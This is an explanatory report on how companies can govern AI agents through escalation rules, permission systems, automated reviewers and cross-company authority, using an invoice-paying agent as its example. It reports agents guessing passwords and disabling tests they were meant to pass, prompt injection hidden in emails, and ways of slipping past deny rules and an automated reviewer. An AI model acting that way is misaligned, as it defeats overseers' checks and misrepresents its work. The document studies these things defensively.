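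A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because outsiders keep sending requests that the drafters never imagined. A company that adds auditors to its list may next hear from a liquidator, or from a supplier who wants payment in cryptocurrency. The policy therefore needs a clause for whatever it leaves out, such as:

> If no rule covers an action, the agent must not take it or any other action with the same effect. It must send the case to the accounts manager and may continue with unrelated invoices. The manager's answer applies only to that case, unless the finance director adopts it as a rule.

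Without the words "any other action with the same effect", the agent could paste the payment list into its reply instead of attaching it. Limiting the answer to one case keeps a hurried decision from becoming company policy.

### What triggers an escalation

The clause works only if something detects that a case is unclear. Software can easily detect an action outside the assigned task. If the agent's job is to pay invoices, the harness can escalate any attempt to open the payroll database without having to judge the reason for it. The auditor's email gets past this check because answering emails is part of the job.

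A check for unusual patterns might catch a problem by looking at several actions together. In Tallam's example, an agent that is normally allowed to send emails is not allowed to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session once it has read confidential material.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose an agent must pay self-employed suppliers within 14 days but hold any invoice without a purchase order, and a self-employed plumber sends an invoice with no order number. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose four layers of rules, covering the whole organisation, the workflow, the agent and the situation. The layers are modelled on human organisations, where higher-level rules prevail. A company-wide rule would therefore override one from the accounts department, but if both rules are at the same level, a person has to choose. The agent checks the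 rules itself in this design, and it could miss a conflict because, as Bandara and colleagues concede, a model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

Repeated refusals are another sign that an agent needs help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agents nearly always saw enough evidence of this, after seven or eight steps on average. About a third still continued until they reached their 80-step limit. Some guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

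Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also caused a few agents to give up on problems that a retry would have solved. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool, the researchers added an external monitor that prompted the agent to review its remaining work when signs of a blockage appeared. The share of the model's repairs that worked once the researchers restored the environment rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

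The harness should therefore count refusals itself. In sample code from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), the harness stops an agent that makes the same call twice within its last five calls. The code only catches exact repeats, so an agent can get past it by changing one character each time. Counting every refusal, however the call is worded, is harder to evade.

### The escalation formula

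A company can combine several triggers into one condition:

escalate if the chance of success < a threshold, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > a limit

The conditions are joined by "or", so an agent has to escalate an $80,000 payment however confident it is. The condition on irreversible actions needs narrowing in practice, because routine emails are irreversible too.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from the same comparison that decides whether a review is worthwhile, the cost of asking against the expected loss from an error:

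threshold = 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

If asking a human costs $5 and an error costs $300, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of success is below 98.3%. For an $80,000 error, the threshold is 99.994%. No agent can estimate its own accuracy that finely, so a separate cost limit is useful.

The formula assumes that the person always answers correctly. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) replaces the 1 with the chance that whoever receives the case gets it right. Shaikh's agents escalate to a stronger model, but the same reasoning applies to people. If the manager decides 95% of such cases correctly, the threshold for the $80,000 error falls to just under 95%. An agent with a 97% chance of being right should then decide alone, provided the 97% is accurate. According to Shaikh, the method fails mainly when agents are confidently wrong.

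### Why an agent's own confidence is a weak trigger

Agents are often confident in results that are wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks, then asked the same models how likely each result was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, while GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%. Across the three models, escalating only results below 70% confidence would have missed 72% of the failures. Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced the share of failures missed to 45%.

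Confidence is even less useful in the middle of a task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how well it separated successes from failures in long research tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.85 at the end but no more than 0.60 halfway through, partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another. If an agent emails the payment list halfway through a task, a reliable warning at the end comes too late.

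Changes in confidence don't help much either. In Kaddour's study, two of the models usually became less confident as they worked, but about equally on tasks they completed and tasks they failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

Training may help agents predict when they will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding small models when their confidence matched their results, which gave a usable early signal of failure in two text-based environments. The main model learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

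Models also differ in how they apply an instruction to "escalate if unsure". DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. A company that switched between them would therefore change which cases are escalated, even if it kept the same instructions. When the researchers stated how serious an error would be and allowed more reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A model they trained to calculate when to escalate was almost perfect when it knew the accuracy, but only about 84% correct when it had to estimate it.

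A company's own records usually give a better estimate of an agent's chance of success than the confidence the agent reports. If staff had to correct 8 of the last 100 invoices without an order number, the agent's chance of handling the next one correctly is about 92%.

### One case, from the clerk to the regulator

The agent holds its reply to the auditor and sends the case to an accounts clerk. Roitman recommends that such a handoff include the original task, what the agent has done and tried, why it stopped, a saved state to resume from, and a suggested next step labelled as a suggestion. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents' requests for help nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had checked.

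The clerk searches the sent folder and finds that on Friday the agent emailed the same address a payment list containing the names and bank details of 340 self-employed suppliers. The agent was responding to a request for "missing paperwork", which it may send without approval.

The case is now a possible data breach, which the clerk has no authority to settle. If the company is in the European Union, the GDPR generally gives it 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The internal deadlines have to fit within that time:

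| Who has the case | Deadline | What they decide | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | 1 hour | Whether the request is genuine | The reply |
| Data protection officer | 4 hours | What data left the company and whom it affects | Every email the agent sends outside the company |
| Chief financial officer | End of the day | Whether the agent may restart, and with what limits | The whole agent, if nobody knows how far the problem extends |
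| Data protection authority | Notice due within 72 hours | Whether to investigate or order changes | Whatever the authority orders |

If the officer confirms the leak at noon on Monday, the company has until noon on Thursday to give notice. It can send an incomplete notice and add details later, so an unfinished investigation is no reason to wait. It must also tell the suppliers without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk, which seems likely with bank details.

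When someone misses an internal deadline, the case should go to the next level automatically while the work stays suspended. The data protection officer also needs a way to bypass a chief financial officer who chose the agent and would rather not report its mistake. EU law helps by forbidding companies to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job.

### Who may stop the whole system

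The clerk should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, but only the chief financial officer should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart could send out another list, while a mistaken stop delays some invoices by a day. This arrangement doesn't suit every system. People could die if someone switches off an agent that dispatches ambulances, so its operators need a manual replacement ready before they give every employee a stop button.

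People who have the authority to stop something may still fail to use it. Airlines set limits on speed, rate of descent and other aspects of a landing approach, and pilots who are outside those limits near the ground are supposed to abandon the landing and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reported that they did so in only about 3% of such cases. Most of these landings end safely, so continuing rarely feels like a mistake. Some crews may also have judged correctly that the limits were stricter than necessary. Even so, this is a poor record for a clear rule applied by highly trained people with full authority to stop.

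Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle had more success. In 2002 it adapted a practice from Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. Its staff had to report anything likely to harm a patient and stop any activity that could make the harm worse. Furman and Caplan (2007), in *Applying the Toyota Production System*, found that reports rose from an average of 3 a month in 2002 to 285 a month in 2006. Nurses made 44% of the reports and non-clinical support staff 23%. The hospital had a 24-hour hotline and visible backing from senior executives, and it dealt with most reports within a day. Not every report stopped work, so these figures don't show how often staff stopped a colleague in the middle of a procedure.

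The two cases suggest that permission to stop the agent isn't enough. A clerk who stops it over a harmless email should get a quick answer and no blame, or the clerk may not stop it next time.

### Emergencies

Waiting for approval sometimes causes harm. Suppose a pipe bursts on a Saturday, and a contractor wants a $12,000 deposit before pumping out the warehouse. The contractor isn't an approved supplier, and the finance manager isn't answering the phone.

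American nuclear regulation allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must first approve the departure. If the departure breaches the plant's technical specifications, the operating company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour and send a written report within 60 days.

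The company with the flooded warehouse could adopt a smaller version:

- **Who:** the duty manager or a named deputy, never the agent or the person asking for the money
- **When:** only if waiting for normal approval would cause serious harm and no permitted action would prevent it
- **How much:** one payment, up to $15,000, to a contractor the manager has phoned on an independently found number
- **How long:** until midnight, with no automatic renewal
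- **Review:** by someone else on the next working day, with power to suspend the manager's right to grant exceptions

The exception lets a person act with fewer checks, but the agent still can't act without a person. The duty manager makes the payment by hand, so no one has to expand the agent's permissions and remember to restore them on Monday. The reviewer should judge the decision by what the manager knew on Saturday, since the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the exception was reasonable. If the company grants the same exception every month, the situation is no longer an emergency and needs an ordinary rule.

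### When there are too many cases

A company whose agents take 20,000 actions a day and escalate 2% of them has 400 cases to settle. At six minutes each, that is 40 hours of review a day. The 2% rate is realistic for some work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites usage data in which agents escalated between 1% and 3% of the time, which would mean 20 to 60 hours of review a day for this company.

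If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, the company needs seven people. Suppose it has five, who can settle 300 cases a day. The backlog grows by 100 a day, and after ten working days it reaches 1,000 cases, so a new case waits more than three days. The company may still have a written rule that a person decides every unclear case, but its real rule depends on how it copes:

| How the company copes | What happens to the 400 daily cases |
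|---|---|
| It refuses cases that wait longer than a day | The software eventually refuses a quarter of them unread |
| It allows cases that wait longer than a day | A quarter eventually go ahead unread |
| Reviewers hurry | Each case gets four and a half minutes instead of six |
| It escalates only the riskiest 1.5% of actions | Reviewers read 300 properly, and the agents decide the other 100 |

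Escalating fewer cases is the most defensible of these because the company can choose which ones to leave out, though its choice will be imperfect. When Turan asked an AI model to score the risk of 125 difficult actions, no threshold caught every dangerous action without also escalating nearly every safe one. Three simulated reviewers also disagreed about the same actions. The cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the outcome of an unclear case may depend on who reviews it.

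Review teams need more capacity than the usual caseload requires so that they can recover from surges. Seven reviewers can settle 420 cases a day, 20 more than usually arrive. If a faulty update doubles the number of arrivals to 800 for one day, 380 cases remain that evening, and the team needs 19 working days to clear them. Nine reviewers, who can settle 540 a day, would have 260 left and clear them in about two days.

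When there is a backlog, reviewers should start with the cases where delay or error could do the most harm, rather than work in order of arrival. Otherwise the email from Alder's supposed auditor could wait behind 300 questions about missing order numbers. Reviewers should also look for cases with a shared cause. If 100 of the day's 400 cases come from one supplier that has changed its invoice format, a single decision about the format would settle all 100 and reduce the workload to a level five people can handle.

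## How software enforces the rules

The company in the opening example doesn't let its invoice agent change suppliers' bank details, and it could enforce that rule in three ways. It could give the agent's account read-only access to the bank-details field. It could leave write access in place and have the harness use a fixed rule to block any tool call that would change the field. Or it could write "never change a supplier's bank details" in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to obey.

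All three normally work. But an email might contain hidden text claiming that the finance director has lifted the ban. An agent restricted only by its instructions may treat this claim as true and change the account. If the harness applies a fixed rule, the agent may still attempt the change, but its call fails. If the agent's login has no write access, the change fails even if the agent tries a route that the harness doesn't check, such as importing a spreadsheet of supplier records.

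| Method | What stops the action | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove access | The database refuses the change | Someone restores the access, or the agent obtains another account's password | The agent can't do legitimate work that needs the access |
| Fixed rule | The harness blocks matching calls | A call that the rule doesn't match has the same effect | Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date |
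| Instruction | The model doesn't attempt it | The model misreads the instruction, loses it or follows someone else's | Almost nothing, but there is no guarantee |

### Why Singapore prefers fixed limits

IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits that work the same way every time, especially for higher-risk actions. An access control stops the agent from calling a tool, while an agent that is only instructed not to use the tool can still call it. If steps must happen in a set order, building that order into the workflow is more robust than asking the agent to follow it. A company can also define a system-level limit once for everyone, whereas instructions vary from user to user.

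Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses fixed limits for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or account numbers, so it can't reveal them in response to a malicious email. But the ceiling alone wouldn't catch a payment to the wrong employee if the total stayed the same.

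Instructions affect what agents attempt, but their protection is lost if they are removed. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites research in which deleting one sentence about the scope of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Instructions can also be lost in normal use. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a limit that a user states in conversation can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so the company recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

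Removing access is more reliable, but it also hinders permitted work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without common corporate restrictions. Under the strictest set, the agents could reach only listed internet addresses, could write only to a few folders and had no administrator rights. Every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

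Seven tasks became impossible, which could explain up to 7.9 points of an agent's loss. On other tasks, agents kept trying until time ran out or produced a wrong solution. The researchers hadn't told the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered each one by running into an error. Listing the limits in an agent's instructions, as well as enforcing them in software, may reduce this wasted effort.

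IMDA also supports using AI models to check for problems such as harmful content, which takes too many forms for a fixed list to cover. Where a limit is less reliable, it recommends more monitoring or human review.

### Which rule comes first

A single action can match several rules, so the software needs an order for applying them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-stage order. The software first applies deny rules, which block a class of actions no matter what anyone asks. It then applies allow rules, which let a class of actions run without human approval. A person reviews the remaining actions.

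The company might write one deny rule, for any change to a supplier's bank details. It might also write one allow rule, for payments that match a purchase order and keep the month's total to that bank account under $5,000. The agent's three actions then turn out as follows:

| Action | Deny rule | Allow rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank account | Matches | Not checked | Blocked |
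| Pay $300 for printer paper | No match | Matches | Runs without review |
| Pay $80,000 | No match | No match | Waits for the finance manager |

Checking deny rules before allow rules protects the company when an allow rule is too broad. If an administrator later lets the agent "edit supplier records" so that it can correct addresses, the new rule also covers bank details, but the deny rule for bank details still prevents the agent from changing them.

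The drawback of a deny rule is that it can't have exceptions. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule describes the action more precisely. A company that denied every edit to supplier records would have to narrow that rule to allow address corrections.

Claude Code also has "ask" rules, which it checks after deny rules and before allow rules. An ask rule would keep the manager's review of the $80,000 payment even if someone widened the allow rule to "any payment that matches a purchase order". Without the ask rule, that change would remove the review, perhaps without the person noticing.

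Even when software checks rules in the right order, a rule can miss the action it was written to block. A rule that blocks commands starting with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual way of writing a command and isn't a security boundary.

### What "no payments to new suppliers" loses in code

Suppose the finance director adds "no payments to new suppliers" to the policy. A programmer has to decide what makes a supplier new. The software could block a payment if the supplier's record is less than 90 days old, if the company has never paid the supplier, or if it has never paid that bank account. All three tests are reasonable, but they give different results:

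| Payment | Record under 90 days old | Supplier never paid | Bank account never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a fake supplier added four months ago and never paid | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| To Alder Paper, at an account number from a fraudster | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| To an old supplier whose record staff recreated last week without its payment history | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
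| To a fake supplier that received a $10 test payment last year | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The director probably meant "suppliers we have no reason to trust yet", but no field in the database records that. The other words are unclear too. "Payments" might include repaying an employee who bought something from the supplier with their own card. "No" might mean "never" or "not without approval". If it means "never", a person has to make each supplier's first payment, or the supplier will always count as new.

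Built-in software controls rarely cover everything in a developer's written security rules. Yan compared the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. Only 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and who must approve it. Under looser standards, the share was about 16%.

A ban on one specific command is easy to turn into a deny rule, but "Never commit secrets" is not, because the built-in controls can't read a file's contents. They also can't apply the condition in "Publish only when cutting a release", since a deny rule would block every publication and an ask rule would interrupt every one. Some teams may enforce such rules with their own code, though Yan didn't measure this. The instruction file doesn't show which rules are enforced by software, so a developer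 can easily assume that they all are.

*ActPlane* (2026) reports much better results with a purpose-built rule language. AI agents turned all 607 policies into working rules, and only two needed a second attempt. About 28% of the policies needed a condition about earlier events, and about 35% needed an exception. The researchers included only policies they judged an operating system could enforce, so the result doesn't contradict Yan's. Working code can still enforce the wrong thing, as all three tests for a new supplier show.

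There is no complete way to check that the written policy and the code give the same answer in every situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can test this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a useful partial check, in which software translates each coded rule back into plain language without seeing the original, then compares the two. A finance director who read "block payments to suppliers whose record is less than 90 days old" might notice that the rule ignores changed bank accounts. The company can also use the four payments in the table as test cases, after the director decides what should happen to each.

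### An AI model as the reviewer

Whether an action is allowed sometimes depends on what the user meant, which a fixed rule can't judge. Cheng and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for explicit prohibitions and an AI model to judge ambiguous actions. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default in 2026, works broadly like this.

The software applies the deny, ask and allow rules first. It then lets the agent read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the automated reviewer.

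The automated reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls so that instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer lacks some relevant facts. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

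Reviews have two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and in Anthropic's tests it wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter stopped. This reduces the wrong blocks to 0.4% but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

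The automated reviewer may never approve certain classes of action, even if the user asks for them. The built-in class is data exfiltration, which means sending code, secrets or other private data to an outside destination. Only a person can let such an action through, by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. Companies can add their own classes. Other dangerous actions, such as releasing software to live systems, stay blocked unless an exception applies or the user requests that exact action. A general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history.

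The automated reviewer is a model that interprets rules written in ordinary sentences, so even a "never" rule works only if the model recognises the action. In an early test, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells companies to put a deny rule in their centrally managed settings, which blocks the action before it reaches the reviewer. Individual developers can't override that rule, but they can cancel some of the reviewer's weaker blocks by adding exceptions to their own settings.

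When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, automatic review resumes. This safeguard works only when a user is present. In most unattended runs, the software refuses the blocked action but lets the agent keep working, so it can try other approaches.

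### How well the automated reviewer performs

The automated reviewer did better than people in both the test with planted commands and the comparison of real sessions. In the real sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

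Those percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, from accounts that agreed to share data. They could differ even if both methods allowed equal harm. For example, each method could handle the same number of sessions, with 63 in each group containing serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

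The grading is another weakness, because the AI model that did it also had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for each action, and the automated reviewer makes most of its mistakes about consent. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will count some unwanted actions as requested and make the automated reviewer look better than it is. Anthropic reports no comparison between these grades and human judgements.

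Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the results on unseen attacks are more informative. On those, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss nearly 8%. Real work contains few attacks this malicious, so neither figure measures how much harm gets through in practice.

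In a separate test, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode through prompt injection, and none succeeded. This result is little evidence of how well the automated reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average.

### Whether an AI check can count as human approval

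An automated reviewer, however accurate, can't satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision. California, for example, requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so an insurer can't comply by having a second AI model check the first one's denials.

Companies have more freedom to change their own rules, and whether they should depends on why they wrote them. If managers approve large payments only to catch errors, and tests show that software catches more, the company has a good reason to change the rule. It should do so openly, or its auditors will still believe that a manager checks each payment. If the rule is meant to make someone answerable for the money, catching more errors doesn't serve that purpose.

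A user who switches on automated review makes a real decision, much like a commander choosing where an armed drone may patrol, but doesn't decide on any particular action. The user might argue that this amounts to approving whatever the review allows, but it wouldn't meet the ICO's test, because the ICO expects a person to take part in each decision about an individual.

Claude Code separates approval by a person from approval by an automated reviewer. If a company requires a person to approve an action, or a tool's maker marks it as needing the user's consent, the request bypasses the automated reviewer and goes to the user. In a mode that never asks questions, the software refuses the action. IMDA similarly recommends using automated monitoring to supplement human oversight.

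### How users weaken the rules

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. The invoice agent would have a similar loophole if it could run any spreadsheet macro and a macro could make payments.

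Users had also turned off permission checks at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. Anthropic recommends this only in isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer, and many of these sessions may have run in such environments. But convenience is a strong motive. The payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

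Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on. Narrower ones remain, so a rule that allows one script may still let the agent run it with a destructive option. A company can close this gap by sending nearly all shell commands to the automated reviewer, which adds a short delay to each. The company can also prevent staff from turning off the checks, and its deny rules apply even when the checks are off. If many employees have written broad allow rules, the company should ask whether it requires approval too often.

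### When people are too slow

Stock-trading software can do enormous damage before anyone has time to approve or stop its orders. The American broker Knight Capital had left an obsolete function in the software that sent its customers' orders to the market. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some orders triggered the old function. The software then couldn't recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

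The orders went out at an average of nearly 1,500 a second, so nobody could have approved them individually. Investment Executive reported that the fault generated automated emails before the market opened, but the firm didn't act on them. Knight also had a tool for monitoring its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm hadn't linked it to order entry. Orders therefore continued after Knight passed its own capital limits and while technicians looked for the fault.

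SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

Software compares each order with these pre-trade limits before the order reaches the market. People still decide how much risk to accept, but they do so beforehand, when they have time to think. A check that compared the shares Knight was buying with the shares its customers had ordered could have stopped the excess orders within seconds, if it ran separately from the faulty software. Automatic limits can also stop legitimate orders on an unusually busy day, so a firm needs someone available who can investigate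 and restart trading.

The invoice agent needs a similar limit in case a faulty update makes it pay every invoice repeatedly. If the company normally pays about $40,000 a day, it could ask its bank to refuse any payment that would bring the agent's total for the day above $150,000. That leaves room for an occasional $80,000 payment, and the bank would enforce the limit even if the company's software failed. The company should also remove any payment tool that the agent no longer uses, since Knight could have avoided its loss by deleting the old function.

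## How duties are divided between organisations

When a company asks its bank to cap the invoice agent's payments, the bank starts enforcing one of the company's rules. Other organisations also have some control over the agent. IMDA describes a chain from the developer of the AI model, through the firms that supply platforms, finished systems and tools, to the deployer and its users.

Suppose the agent is about to pay Alder Paper $80,000. In a common arrangement, the provider has built the agent on another company's model, which runs on that company's servers:

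| Organisation | What it can see | What it can block | What it usually promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text the agent sends to the model, and the replies | Requests the model refuses, or the whole account if the customer breaks the usage policy | To protect data and keep the service running, but not that the answers are right |
| Provider of the agent | The proposed payment and the approval record, if its contract allows | Any tool call, through the harness | That the product works broadly as described, with a cap on damages |
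| Tool supplier, here the bank | The amount, the account numbers and the login that sent the order | Payments that exceed a limit or fail a security check | To carry out orders that pass its security checks |
| Deployer | The invoice, the delivery records and its history with Alder | Anything the agent does, by switching it off | To pay Alder, and to follow the other firms' terms of use |
| End user, here the finance manager | Whatever the approval request shows, and any records the manager looks up | This payment | To follow company policy, as an employee |

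The deployer has to supply the reviewer because only it can check whether the paper arrived and the price is right. The bank has the last chance to stop the payment but knows little about why the company owes the money. The provider can build an approval step that nobody can skip but can't make a manager read the request.

The model developer's ability to oversee a model depends on where it runs. If a customer runs it on computers separate from the developer's, the developer may be unable to see or stop what it does after delivery.

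### What the contracts should settle

IMDA advises deployers to look for contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the gaps in those terms are too large. Where AI actions need human approval, the contract should also cover who may change the approval settings, how much notice the provider gives before it replaces the model, and who keeps the records. Without that notice, a company may rely on an error rate it measured with an earlier model.

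Software contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees. If the agent costs $1,000 a month, the company could recover at most $12,000 of an $80,000 loss, even if it proved that a fault in the agent caused it. The provider has a fair reason for the cap, since it can't insure every payment a customer makes when it receives only $12,000 a year from that customer. The company should therefore set its approval threshold as if it will bear nearly all of the loss.

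Agents from outside suppliers can also be hard to observe. IMDA suggests asking for a separate identity for each agent, narrowly limited access keys, and logs of tool calls. A company that can't get these can choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

### When one company's agent asks another's to act

Suppose a buyer tells the company's purchasing agent to order up to $6,000 of matte paper from Alder. The agent sends the order to Alder's sales agent, which then books a truck through a haulage firm's agent.

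Each company's approval rules apply to its own commitments. The buyer's company decides whether its agent may place an order, and Alder, the seller, decides whether its agent may accept it. If Alder requires its credit manager to approve any sale on credit above $5,000, a $6,000 order on credit needs approval from both the buyer and the credit manager. Both are needed because the buyer knows nothing about Alder's credit risk and the credit manager doesn't know how much paper the buyer's company needs. If Alder's agent offers glossy paper for $5,500 instead, the buyer has to approve the change even though the price is lower, because the original approval was for matte.

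Companies disagree about whether a user's permission should be enough for an agent to use another company's service. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Perplexity argued that the agent has the same permissions as the customer it works for. Amazon argued that an outside agent must identify itself and respect a shop's decision on whether to allow it. Amazon has a good case for identification, since a shop can't apply its rules for agents if it can't tell them from ordinary customers. Letting shops exclude any agent they like is harder to justify, because a large shop could use that power to keep out competitors.

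The buyer's approval can get lost at several points. The company's agent might reword the order and leave out "matte". Alder's agent might book the truck in Alder's name, so the haulage firm can't tell what the buyer approved or how long the approval lasts. If the buyer cancels at noon, the cancellation may reach Alder after the truck has left. Each company might also assume that another has already checked.

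IMDA recommends that agents communicate in a fixed format instead of free text, which helps with the first problem. If "paper finish" is a required field, an agent can't drop it by accident. Alder's software also needs to check for cancellations just before it dispatches the truck, the same last-moment check that a change to bank details needs.

### Proving whose authority an agent has

If the purchasing agent writes "my manager has approved this", Alder has no reason to believe it, because a fraudster's agent could write the same sentence.

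A more reliable method is for the company to issue a signed digital credential for the order. The credential identifies the agent and the buyer and states that the agent may order up to $6,000 of matte paper from Alder until Friday. Alder checks the signature with the company's public key and asks the company's system whether the credential is still valid. These checks prove that the company gave the agent this authority, but not that the buyer thought about the order or that nobody had stolen the buyer's password.

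IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically and which is linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The company should keep all these identities in a central system so that it can find and remove agents it no longer needs. If five agents share one login, the bank's records can't show which of them made a payment, and the company can't block one without blocking the rest.

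Permissions should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable. With IMDA's rule of thumb that users can't give an agent wider permissions than their own, an agent's authority is whatever falls within all three of these limits:

agent's authority = what the user may do ∩ what the user delegated ∩ what the agent's own account allows

When several spending limits apply to an agent, it must stay within the lowest. For example, if the buyer may spend $10,000, the agent's account allows $8,000, and the buyer delegated $6,000 for this order, the agent may spend up to $6,000.

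The limit also has to hold when an agent delegates. If the purchasing agent starts three smaller agents to compare suppliers and gives each its own permission to spend $6,000, together they could spend $18,000. The company can split the $6,000 among them or make them draw on one shared balance. Splitting is simpler, but an agent with $2,000 can't place a $5,000 order even if the others spend nothing.

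A shared agent can let people get around access controls. Suppose a clerk who isn't allowed to see salaries asks an office agent for the payroll total by department. The agent has access to payroll because the HR director also uses it, so it answers. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a program that misused its own permissions on a user's behalf. To prevent it, the software should check the clerk's permissions as well as the agent's on each request.

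The rule can't apply to every agent, though. An employee who has forgotten a password can't reset it alone, so Dayos lets its IT agent do it. The agent uses authority from the IT department, which decided in advance when a reset is allowed, and the employee only makes the request. IMDA therefore recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user.

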